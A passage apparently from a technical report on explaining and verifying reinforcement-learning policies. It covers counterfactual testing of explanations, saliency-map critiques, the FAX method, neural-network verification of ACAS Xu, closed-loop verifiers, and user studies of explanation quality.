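An average reward estimated from records instead of a simulator can be wrong if the records omit relevant information. Oberst and Sontag show this with simulated patients who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed glucose levels and diabetes status from 1,000 treatment records, then trained a policy on those records. Two standard estimates of average reward were higher for the new policy than for the one that had produced the records, but the new policy did much worse in the full simulator.

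They then used individual counterfactuals to find out why. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model, which had no glucose data, predicted a quick discharge. The counterfactual wasn't credible, but it exposed the flaw in the model. No choice of structural causal model would have prevented the error, because the learned probabilities were already wrong.

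Some questions are about a single occasion. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have occurred but for the doctor's mistake. An investigator who asks whether a different action by the car would have prevented a particular accident faces the same problem, and success rates alone give only a range for the probability that it would have. Evidence about the hidden factor can narrow that range, so a camera recording of whether the animal in the road stopped would help more than another thousand trials.

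## Checking an explanation by running the policy, and by proof

Anyone who can run a policy on states of their choice can test much of what an explanation claims about the policy. If a claim covers a whole region of states, running the policy gives only statistical evidence, and certainty requires a proof.

### Testing one claim at a time

Suppose a passenger asks why the car didn't brake when the gap was 30 metres and closing at 10 m/s on a dry road, and is told, "The gap was long enough. The road made no difference, and the car was trying to save fuel." To test this answer, we split it into separate claims, work out what each one predicts the car would do in an edited state, and run the policy in that state.

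| Claim | Edit | Predicted action | Actual action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap was long enough | Gap of 15 m | Brake | Brake (score 5) | Supported |
| The road made no difference | Wetness of 1 | Don't brake | Brake (score 10) | Refuted |
| The car was trying to save fuel | None | None | None | Undecided |

The third claim remains undecided because the car's state doesn't include fuel, and almost any pattern of braking is compatible with the goal of saving fuel. The tester should write down each prediction before running the policy, because people can find an explanation for nearly any result after seeing it.

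The result also depends on which edit the tester tries. At this gap and speed, the car brakes only if the wetness is above 0.5. If the tester had tried a wetness of 0.4, the score would have been −2 and the false claim about the road would have passed the test. "The road makes no difference here" is a claim about every level of wetness, so a single edit can refute it but not establish it. One successful edit proves the opposite claim, that the road can make a difference, but a failed edit at 0.4 does not disprove it.

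Some edits produce states whose values contradict each other. Suppose the policy also reads the time to contact, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the tester changes only the gap, shortening it to 15 metres and leaving the time to contact at 3 seconds, the policy gets a combination that no drive produces, and its action there is poor evidence about normal driving. The tester should update the time to contact as well or mark the claim undecided.

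### Stories about saliency maps

An early case of such testing concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that most affect a network's output. Researchers often make them by blurring each part in turn and measuring how much the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers used these maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. It searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was just more maps.

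Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against this. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims: a certain object is salient, which means the agent has learned to recognise a certain thing, which results in a certain behaviour. Each part must then be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it.

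For their own experiments they used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose internal state the experimenter can set. If the experimenter moves an enemy, the game redraws the screen correctly, whereas blurring pixels produces screens the game would never show. They warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

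The first test used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents are widely said to learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the saliency map did highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways and found that the highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original highlighting, so the highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

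This is clearer evidence against the inference from the saliency map than against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. Aiming is a behaviour, so an agent could aim at tunnels even if the saliency method highlighted them unevenly. A direct test would be to move the tunnel and count how often the agent sends the ball into it.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number. In separate runs, they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random values, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Every version changed the reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, so the policy does depend on the displayed score. But the score's salience hardly differed between versions, so it didn't indicate how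 much each change would harm the agent's performance. The test also doesn't show why the score matters. The agent may use it to keep track of where it is in a memorised route, as Atrey and colleagues suggest, or unfamiliar numbers may simply disrupt the network.

Atrey and colleagues also tested whether the agent in the same game had learned to watch for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this. The correlations between distance and salience for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, and from −0.06 to 0.04 when the researchers changed the enemies' positions. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them.

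### A language model that tests its own explanation

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automate the testing of claims. They build on explainable AI (XAI) programs in which a large language model answers questions about another model by choosing explanation tools, running them and writing up the output. The writing is fluent even when the tools' output is wrong. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), adds a round of testing between the first draft and the final answer.

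In that round, the language model lists the claims in its draft, notes the evidence for each, and plans up to three tests for each doubtful claim. It has two tools for these tests. State Editing changes named features of the state and runs the policy on the result. MACE searches for counterfactual states and keeps only those in which the policy changes its action. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out the most important moments of an episode, can suggest claims for the draft but not confirm them. The final answer keeps the supported claims, removes or rewrites the refuted ones, and either leaves out the undecided ones or words them cautiously.

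In an example from Kim and colleagues, the draft explanation is that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. To test this, the language model can remove everything related to iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim counts as refuted.

CRAFTER-XAI-Bench was built to evaluate FAX. It is based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. The benchmark uses three policies trained with the DQN algorithm, each with different rewards. One policy seeks diamonds, another hoards items, and the third loses reward for attacking monsters, so it avoids attacking them. Two of these policies may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain the action. The benchmark has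 41 scenarios, each made up of a policy, a state and a question. Ten questions are about why the policy acted as it did, eleven are about what it would do if something changed, ten are about when it would take a certain action, and ten are about its plans.

The score measures how well an explanation predicts the policy's actions. The language model that FAX runs on also evaluates the explanation. It reads the explanation and writes five tests, each with an edit to the state and the action that the explanation implies. The program then runs the policy on each edited state and counts the correct predictions. With three runs per scenario, there are about 615 tests for each method.

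| Method | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Output of several explanation tools, without a language model | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model free to use the tools as it likes | 0.18 |
| FAX without claim testing | 0.17 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of claim testing | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The reflection row is a control for the possibility that FAX does better only because it gets a second chance to write its answer. In that version, the language model considers which parts of its draft to keep, revise or remove, then rewrites the answer without running any tests. Its score of 0.18 comes from a separate scoring run in which the unrevised drafts also got 0.18, so reflection alone gained nothing. FAX got 0.40 in that run and beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

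The evaluator also rated each answer's fluency and informativeness from 0 to 1, but these ratings did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Every method that used a language model scored at least 0.96 for fluency and 0.84 for informativeness, including those whose predictions failed more than 80 per cent of the time.

### How much the FAX scores show

A score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that the score isn't the share of true statements in an explanation, because the evaluator has to turn statements into tests and can make mistakes. When they used a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX's score fell to 0.28, against 0.17 for the next best method. FAX's lead over the other methods seems solid, but its score depends a great deal on the evaluator. It would also help to compare the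 score with that of a trivial predictor that always expects the action from the unedited state.

The tests also depend on the explanation being evaluated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation describing two or three simple behaviours may get easier tests than one describing the policy's general strategy. FAX's answers can also include the results of edits already tried on the policy, and if the evaluator reuses one of those edits, the prediction is bound to be right. In a second set of experiments, on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave tests that copied an edit from the explanation only 0.3 of the normal weight. Their description of the Crafter score doesn't mention this reduction, so some of the improvement may come from repeated edits. Using a fixed set of test states for all methods would remove both problems.

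The evaluation also lacks a control that runs the policy as often as FAX does, but on edits that don't target particular claims. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from testing claims and how much from seeing the policy's actions in more states. FAX uses about 38,700 tokens (word fragments a language model reads and writes) per question, compared with 14,900 without claim testing. No people took part in the evaluation, so it doesn't show whether reading FAX's answers would help anyone understand the policies better.

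The experiments on tabular data show how a benchmark can mislead. The models predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, and each test was to predict only whether an edit would raise or lower the model's probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX 0.70. A language model has already learned that high glucose goes with diabetes, so it can predict how a sensible diabetes model will behave without examining it. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. FAX scored 0.71 on the retrained models, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text. Accurate predictions are evidence for an explanation only if someone who knows the task but not the model would have predicted less accurately.

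### What "inherently faithful" means

Kim and colleagues call State Editing and their counterfactual search "inherently faithful", meaning that one can check whether the tool's central statement is true by running the policy, and that the explanation uses the result of that run rather than an estimate. For example, "In the edited state $s'$, the policy chooses $a$" is true exactly when $\pi(s') = a$. SHAP doesn't qualify, because no single run of the policy could show whether its numbers are right.

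The term is accurate for point claims but misleading if readers apply it to the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a verified counterfactual proves neither a unique cause nor a rule that holds everywhere. This matters because people mostly ask for reasons. Suppose that removing the iron does stop the agent from making a pickaxe. The agent may have learned to make pickaxes in order to mine iron, or it may have learned to make them in caves, which the network recognises partly by the iron. Removing the iron would have the same effect in either case, so the test supports the claim that the iron affected the action but doesn't show which explanation is right.

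A "refuted" label can be wrong as well. Suppose the toy car is 20 metres behind another vehicle on a fairly wet road ($w = 0.8$), closing at 15 m/s. Its score is 26 and it brakes. Drying the road lowers the score to 10, and reducing the closing speed to 5 m/s instead lowers it to 6. The car still brakes in both cases, so a tester who changes one variable at a time would reject both "It braked because of the wet road" and "It braked because it was closing fast". But if we make both changes, the score falls to −10 and the car doesn't brake. When an edit leaves the action unchanged, it's worth repeating it together with changes to the other likely causes before rejecting the claim.

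### Random samples from a region

Many explanations include region claims, such as "On a dry road at 10 m/s, it brakes at every gap up to 15 metres." If the policy is a neural network, we can draw random states from the region and run the policy on each. Suppose 300 independent draws all come out as claimed. If the true share of violations in the region is $p$, the probability of getting no violation is

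$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

This is 5 per cent when $p$ is just under 0.01, so the violation rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For $n$ samples without a violation, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

A 1 per cent limit on the violation rate may be much weaker than it sounds. If the policy makes 1,000 decisions an hour in states like these, the limit still allows 10 violations an hour. Lowering the limit to one violation in 1,000 hours would require about three million samples without a violation.

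The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from a single drive are nearly identical, so they carry far less information than 300 separate draws. We also have to fix the region before looking at the results. If we see a violation at 14.8 metres, shrink the region to 14.5 metres and count the remaining samples again, the 95 per cent no longer holds. New samples from the smaller region would solve this.

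The limit also applies only to the distribution we sampled from. Suppose we took the 300 states from recorded drives and only 10 of them had wet roads. The limit for driving in general is 1 per cent, but for wet roads alone it is about 26 per cent, because it is based on only 10 samples.

Concentrating the samples on the region in question makes us much more likely to find a fault there. The network from an earlier section that imitates the car fails to brake at gaps between 12.1 and 12.4 metres. If we draw 300 gaps uniformly at random between 0 and 100 metres, at 10 m/s, there is a 41 per cent chance that we will miss the fault. If we draw them between 0 and 15 metres, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. A program that searches for violations may find such a fault even sooner, but if it finds nothing we can't use the formula, because it didn't choose its states at random.

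### Proving a region claim

For the toy car we can do better than sampling. Its score is $g = 2v - d + 20w$, which rises with the closing speed and the wetness and falls with the gap. So wherever the gap is at most 15 metres and the closing speed at least 10 m/s,

$$g \ge 2 \times 10 - 15 + 20 \times 0 = 5,$$

and the car always brakes. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many states, with no sampling distribution and no confidence level. It works because a linear formula reaches its lowest value over a box-shaped region at a corner, so it's enough to check the worst corner.

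Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, though the network as a whole isn't linear. Their basic unit, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which case applies to each unit throughout a region, we can write the whole network as a linear formula there and use the corner argument.

When some units could be in either case, a verifier can work with limits on their values. Suppose that a network's score for braking is

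$$12 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x),$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the inputs that lies between −10 and 10 in the region. Each of the two units returns something between 0 and 10. If the verifier treats them separately, the lowest possible score is $12 - 10 - 10 = -8$, so it can't prove that the car always brakes. But the two units are never both positive. If the verifier considers $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$ as separate cases, one unit is 0 in each, and the score is at least 2. The network brakes throughout the region, and the first attempt failed only because its limits were too loose.

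Each split doubles the number of cases. With 300 units there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$, far too many to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers try to split as rarely as possible.

The Reluplex verifier searches for a violation, meaning a state in the region for which the network gives a forbidden output. It treats everything except the ReLUs as linear constraints and solves these with the standard simplex method. It first allows the ReLUs to have impossible values, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. As it runs, it also tightens the limits on every ReLU's value, which often settles other ReLUs without splitting them. In many of the experiments, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was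 enough to settle the rest. If Reluplex finds a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on that state. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violation exists and the claim is proved.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system mapped in an earlier section. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had shown a fault, we could only conclude from the formula above that the fault rate was below about two in a million.

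| Claim | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, flying the same way but more slowly | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
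| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| With large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Four further claims about particular situations | 1 each | All proved |

The engineers decided that the 35 failures were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The other refutation exposed a state in which a network's advice differed from that of the table it was trained to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it. The verifier found the violating states in both cases, but people had to decide whether they mattered.

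A summary of a proved claim can sound broader than the claim itself. In the first row, "straight ahead and approaching" means that the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and on an almost exactly opposite heading, with speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. At those speeds, the two aircraft cross that 300-foot band in less than a sixth of a second. The proof doesn't apply at 1,900 feet. Reports of claims proved for a region should therefore give the region in numbers.

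Reluplex can also check how close the nearest counterfactual state is. Katz and colleagues chose five states for one network and asked whether changing the inputs, each by up to a given amount, could change the advice. For three of the states, no changes of up to 0.1 did. For another, they proved that no counterfactual exists within 0.025 and found one within 0.05, so the nearest is between those distances. The search methods in earlier sections can give only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, because they may miss a nearer one, while a proof can rule out any within a given distance.

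One claim about a single network took 50 hours of computing to prove, and the third row of the table took 110 hours in all. Reluplex also uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It monitors and corrects the rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues say that this doesn't fully guarantee the results. And a proof about a network's outputs doesn't show why the network produces them. The two toy cars compute different formulas but brake in the same states, so the same proofs would hold for both in those states.

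### Proofs about many steps

All of these proofs concern one decision at a time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), which still includes ACAS Xu among its test problems, calls this open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification examines the network as it controls something over time, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance. It aims to prove what this report calls conduct claims.

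*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) followed whole encounters by working backwards from unsafe states, and found that the ACAS Xu networks could lead an aircraft into danger. In one encounter, traced second by second, the distance to the intruder shrinks from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet over eleven seconds, while the advice changes from a weak right turn to a strong one. Proofs that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain head-on situations don't rule out this danger, because the network can still advise the wrong turn or advise a turn too late.

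A closed-loop verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this for each step. If none of these sets includes a crash, no crash can happen within that number of steps.

The toy car shows where this gets difficult. Suppose that it decides every half second, that braking reduces the closing speed by 6 m/s each second, and that it starts on a dry road with a gap between 29 and 31 metres, closing at 10 m/s. After one second the gap is between 19 and 21 metres, so the car brakes in some of the possible states and not in others. Half a second later there are two groups:

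| | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Braked | 14.75 to 15.75 | 7 |
| Didn't brake | 15 to 16 | 10 |
| Smallest box around both | 14.75 to 16 | 7 to 10 |

The box includes a gap of 14.75 metres at 10 m/s, which the car can't reach from any of its starting points. If the verifier carries the whole box forward, it has to include what would happen from that state, and the next box will contain more impossible states. After enough steps, the boxes may include a crash that could never happen. The verifier can track the two groups separately, but then the number of groups keeps growing. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't mean the system is unsafe.

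*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a verifier called CLIPPER that splits both the possible states and the network's units, choosing at each stage the split that it estimates will tighten the limits most. It also tracks how the states at different steps depend on one another, which reduces the number of impossible combinations. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other verifiers on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. In four of the problems, the claim to be proved is false, so no sound verifier could prove it. The table counts how many of the other eight each verifier proved. It also gives the time each one took on an adaptive cruise control problem with six state variables and 50 steps, the closest of the 12 to the toy car.

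| Verifier | Claims proved, out of 8 | Seconds for cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 0.5 |
| CORA | 5 | 60.4 |
| immrax | 3 | 10.0 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 12.0 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 111.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | inconclusive |

This is progress, since CLIPPER took half a second to solve a problem that took the other verifiers at least ten. But the problems are small, with at most 12 state variables and 50 steps, and no verifier proved the claim for a problem with more than six variables. They all failed on a quadrotor drone with 12 variables and on a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables isn't the only obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues say that current verifiers don't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems.

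These proofs also depend on equations for how the environment responds. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete time steps, so a proof covers the calculated states at those steps but not the motion between them. As with a simulator, the result covers only the disturbances included in the equations.

A closed-loop proof for a policy that plays from images would need equations for how every pixel changes after each action. The practical way to support a claim about such a policy's conduct is to run many complete episodes from independently chosen starting points. The formula for random samples applies again, with whole episodes in place of single states. If 300 episodes pass without a crash, the crash rate per episode is below about 1 per cent for starting points and conditions like those in the test.

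## Testing whether people understand the policy better

Running a policy can show that an explanation is true, but not whether people learn from it. To test whether they do, researchers give people a task that requires some knowledge of the policy and compare those who saw the explanation with those who saw something else.

### What each task measures

| Task | What success supports |
|---|---|
| Predict the policy's action in a new state | Correct point claims, and a region claim if the test states are a random sample of the region |
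| Say which of two agents is flawed | That people can tell these two policies apart |
| Name the flaw, or the objects or rewards that matter most | A reason claim chosen from a short list |
| Choose the better agent for a goal | A conduct claim comparing two policies |
| Rate trust or satisfaction | None of the four kinds of claim |

The choice of test states matters as much here as it did for a surrogate's agreement rate. Someone who has learned the two-second rule for the toy car will predict most of its actions correctly, even on soaked roads. But if every test state has a soaked road and a gap between $2v$ and $2v + 20$, they will get every prediction wrong.

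People's scores at predicting the policy's actions need a baseline, such as the score from always guessing its most common action. Even perfect predictions don't show that people know why the policy acts as it does.

### Finding a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who weren't machine learning experts to find a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched the flawed agent and a normal agent each play one full game. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and which of four kinds of object it couldn't see.

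The participants then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and answered the same questions again. Half of them saw the generated counterfactual screens. The other half saw recorded screens on which the agent had taken a different action, each chosen because it was the most similar as measured inside the agent's network.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Also named the flaw after |
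|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screen | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Nearest recorded screen | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

Nobody in the first group named the flaw before seeing the explanations, and guessing would get both answers right 12.5 per cent of the time. Both groups had the same practice, so practice alone can't explain the result. If the two kinds of explanation were equally useful, a gap as large as 27 against 14 would occur less than once in 1,000 such studies.

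The paper's text states that both kinds of explanation made people significantly more successful, but its table shows the second group getting worse. That drop could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.14$, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect).

The generated screens did better even though most were probably invalid. In Huber and colleagues' tests, the agent chose the intended action on these screens only about as often as expected by chance. The recorded screens were real game states, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, and participants found them confusing.

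People could succeed with invalid screens because the flawed agent's ship never moved in its counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues point out that an explanation can reveal this kind of flaw just by leaving one object unchanged while others change. The study therefore shows that a set of screens can reveal which object a policy ignores, but not that any one screen correctly depicts when the agent would act differently.

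The result also concerns only one flaw. Olson and colleagues tried others, but they needed one that people couldn't spot in the videos. An agent that couldn't see bullets, for example, revealed its flaw by hiding under the barriers. The flaw they chose happens to be easy to see in their explanations.

### Identifying strategies and choosing an agent

Huber and colleagues used three MsPacman agents, one rewarded for the normal score, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants recruited online saw five important states for each agent, with the action it took in each. They then picked up to two objects from a list of six that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They earned a point if they picked the object that the agent's reward centred on and no other object except Ms Pac-Man.

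| Group | People | Average points, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals | 28 | 1.18 |
| With GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals | 23 | 1.65 |

Participants who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals did better than those who saw no counterfactuals ($p = 0.001$) and those who saw counterfactuals from the older method ($p = 0.038$). Guessing at random among the five other objects would earn 0.6 points on average, so participants who saw only states and actions had learned little.

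Two features of the design may have inflated the gain. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the older method's group and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the control group. Removing inattentive people from only some groups can create a difference by itself. The counterfactual groups also saw twice as many screens with actions attached, so they may have benefited from the extra examples rather than the contrast between the two screens.

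The same people then chose which agent should play on their behalf to score more points, or to survive longer. None of the three groups did significantly better than another. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice takes knowledge of the game as well as of what each agent pursues. An aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, because it earns points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that longer survival means a higher score.

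The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents best but was apparently less satisfied than the control group, which saw no counterfactuals. A one-sided test of whether the GANterfactual-RL group was more satisfied gave $p = 0.996$, so testing the same data in the other direction would give about 0.004. On a scale from 1 to 5, the control group rated what it had seen 3.77, and the group shown the older method's counterfactuals rated it 3.20.

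Amitai and colleagues found in two studies that COViz's videos and reward bars work better together than separately. People in the studies ranked how much simulated drivers valued changing lanes, driving fast and keeping right. The bars showed a separate value for each of these three rewards, so they gave strong hints about the ranking. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six.

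People with both kinds of explanation also had more information about the agent, so the studies don't show that videos and bars are a particularly good match. Amitai and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars did significantly better than a control group.

### Predicting the next action

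Olson and colleagues decided against asking people to predict actions, because Anderson and colleagues had found that people given explanations sometimes did worse than random guessing. Successful game-playing agents can act in ways people don't expect. Gajcin and Dusparic did ask people to predict actions when they compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, but in a much simpler game, played on a grid of 25 squares, where the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it.

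The user study recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 63 saw RACCER's explanations and 58 saw GANterfactual-RL's. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states with counterfactuals, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. RACCER's group was right 76.19 per cent of the time and the other group 70.94 per cent ($p = 0.0185$), a difference of about one correct answer in 20.

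There was no group without explanations, so we don't know whether either method helped. Someone who knows the rules can guess that the agent will shoot when the dragon is in line with it, and might score nearly as well without an explanation. Both groups might even have done better without counterfactuals, and the same is true of the people who saw recorded screens in the Space Invaders study.

The test states also closely resembled the ones people had studied. Gajcin and Dusparic picked the 20 most informative states and split them at random into ten for study and ten for testing. They showed people only realistic states, although about a quarter of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals in this game were unrealistic. The study therefore doesn't show how people would cope with the method's usual output.

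At the end, participants chose which agent would finish at the lowest cost and which would finish fastest. One agent walked around walls to save costs, while the other chopped through them to save time. RACCER's group chose correctly 53.17 per cent of the time and the other group 58.62 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so neither group had clearly learned the main difference between the agents. Yet RACCER's group rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy, reliable and actionable they rated their explanations.

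### Predicting behaviour from an unfamiliar starting point

Frost and colleagues tested people on situations that their agent rarely meets. The agent could usually reach its goal only from the room where it had trained. Each person watched ten videos of the agent. One group saw random recordings, another saw the agent's most decisive moments, and the third saw what the agent did after an exploration policy had moved it somewhere new.

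In the first task, people saw the agent in a different starting room and picked its actual behaviour from three videos. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach the goal.

| Videos shown | Picked the right behaviour (%) | Predicted success or failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | 4 | 63 |
| Decisive moments | 15 | 64 |
| After the exploration policy | 36.38 | 69 |

In the first task, the third group did significantly better than the others, but guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Each group had only ten people, who answered ten questions each, so the standard error is at least 5 percentage points and a score of 36.38 per cent can't be distinguished from guessing.

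The other two groups did far worse than guessing. One of the two wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had only seen the agent succeed presumably picked it because they expected the agent to succeed again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The recordings were accurate, but they made people overconfident about a situation the recordings didn't cover.

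The second task had 17 to 21 people per group and found no significant differences between the groups. Each of its two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups were.

### Ratings and readability

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a program that lets people click on a state and ask why the agent took an action, why it didn't take another, or when it takes a given action. It answers with diagrams based on a decision tree fitted to the policy. Ten computer science graduate students used a small game in which a taxi collects a passenger to try both PolicyExplainer and an earlier program that answers in sentences.

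All ten participants preferred the diagrams. They rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, increasing their trust and requiring little mental effort, and they rated the text significantly lower. Several gave up on some of the text explanations. The "why" questions took them about 40 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 98 seconds in the text trials they completed.

But timing stopped when participants thought they understood the policy, and nobody checked whether they did. If the decision tree had disagreed with the policy in a tenth of the states, the diagrams would have looked just as clear and participants might well have given the same ratings. More trust is good only if the agent deserves it. This matters because Mishra and colleagues also demonstrated PolicyExplainer with an agent that recommends HIV drugs, and three HIV researchers found the tool easy to use.

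The researchers could have tested understanding with another of their agents, a robot that can carry two boxes but picks up only one at a time. Participants said the explanations helped them make sense of this behavior. Asking them what the robot would do when it reached a second box would have shown whether they had understood it.

The study of SILVER's extension did check people's answers, but against the surrogate rather than the policy. Qian and colleagues showed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a few MsPacman states and a decision tree fitted to a policy, and asked them which action the tree would choose. They measured accuracy and response time over four trials, then asked participants how much they trusted the tree.

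In one example from the paper, feature 12 is 8,493.874, which is below the threshold of 14,173.283, so the reader takes the left branch. Two more comparisons lead to action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can do this without knowing what feature 12 is or what game the agent is playing. A perfect score would show that the tree is readable, but to measure understanding of the original policy, the researchers would have to compare people's answers with the policy's actions, especially in states where the tree and the policy disagree.

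### What a decisive study would hold fixed

Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that counterfactual screens can help people notice which objects a game-playing agent ignores or pursues. The evidence that the screens help people predict actions is weak. They didn't help people choose an agent in the two studies that tested this.

The groups had only 23 to 63 people, so the null results don't prove that the explanations make no difference. If each person answers one question with two options, a study needs about 390 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent correct, though asking each person several questions reduces that number.

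A decisive study would give every group the same policy, the same amount of time and the same number of examples of the policy's actions. If one group sees ten states and a counterfactual for each, the control group should see those ten states plus ten others, with the policy's action in each. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the contrast between two similar states helps, or only the extra examples. A third group should see explanations that are convincing but describe a different policy. If this group reports as much trust as the group with correct explanations, their trust doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true.

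The researchers should also choose the test states before generating any explanations. Some should be a random sample of the states the policy normally visits, and others should come from situations the explanations don't cover. A third set should distinguish the correct rule from plausible wrong ones, as the soaked-road states do for the two-second rule. The researchers should report the three scores separately, because a high score on ordinary states can hide complete failure on the others.

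To measure misplaced confidence, participants can give a probability with each prediction. For a policy with two actions, one can then compute the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the stated probability that the car will brake in test state $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of every answer but right only 60 per cent of the time scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering "50 per cent" every time. If an explanation raises accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent but raises people's confidence from 55 to 90 per cent, the Brier score shows that their predictions have become worse overall.

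The study should also include many policies with different flaws. If it tests only one flawed policy, adding participants gives a more precise estimate of how well people find that flaw, but no information about other flaws. The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations. Students and online workers can stand in for passengers, but not for an accident investigator, who has more time, knows more about the system and can ask for further runs of the policy.

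## Inferring goals, internal workings and behaviour in new conditions

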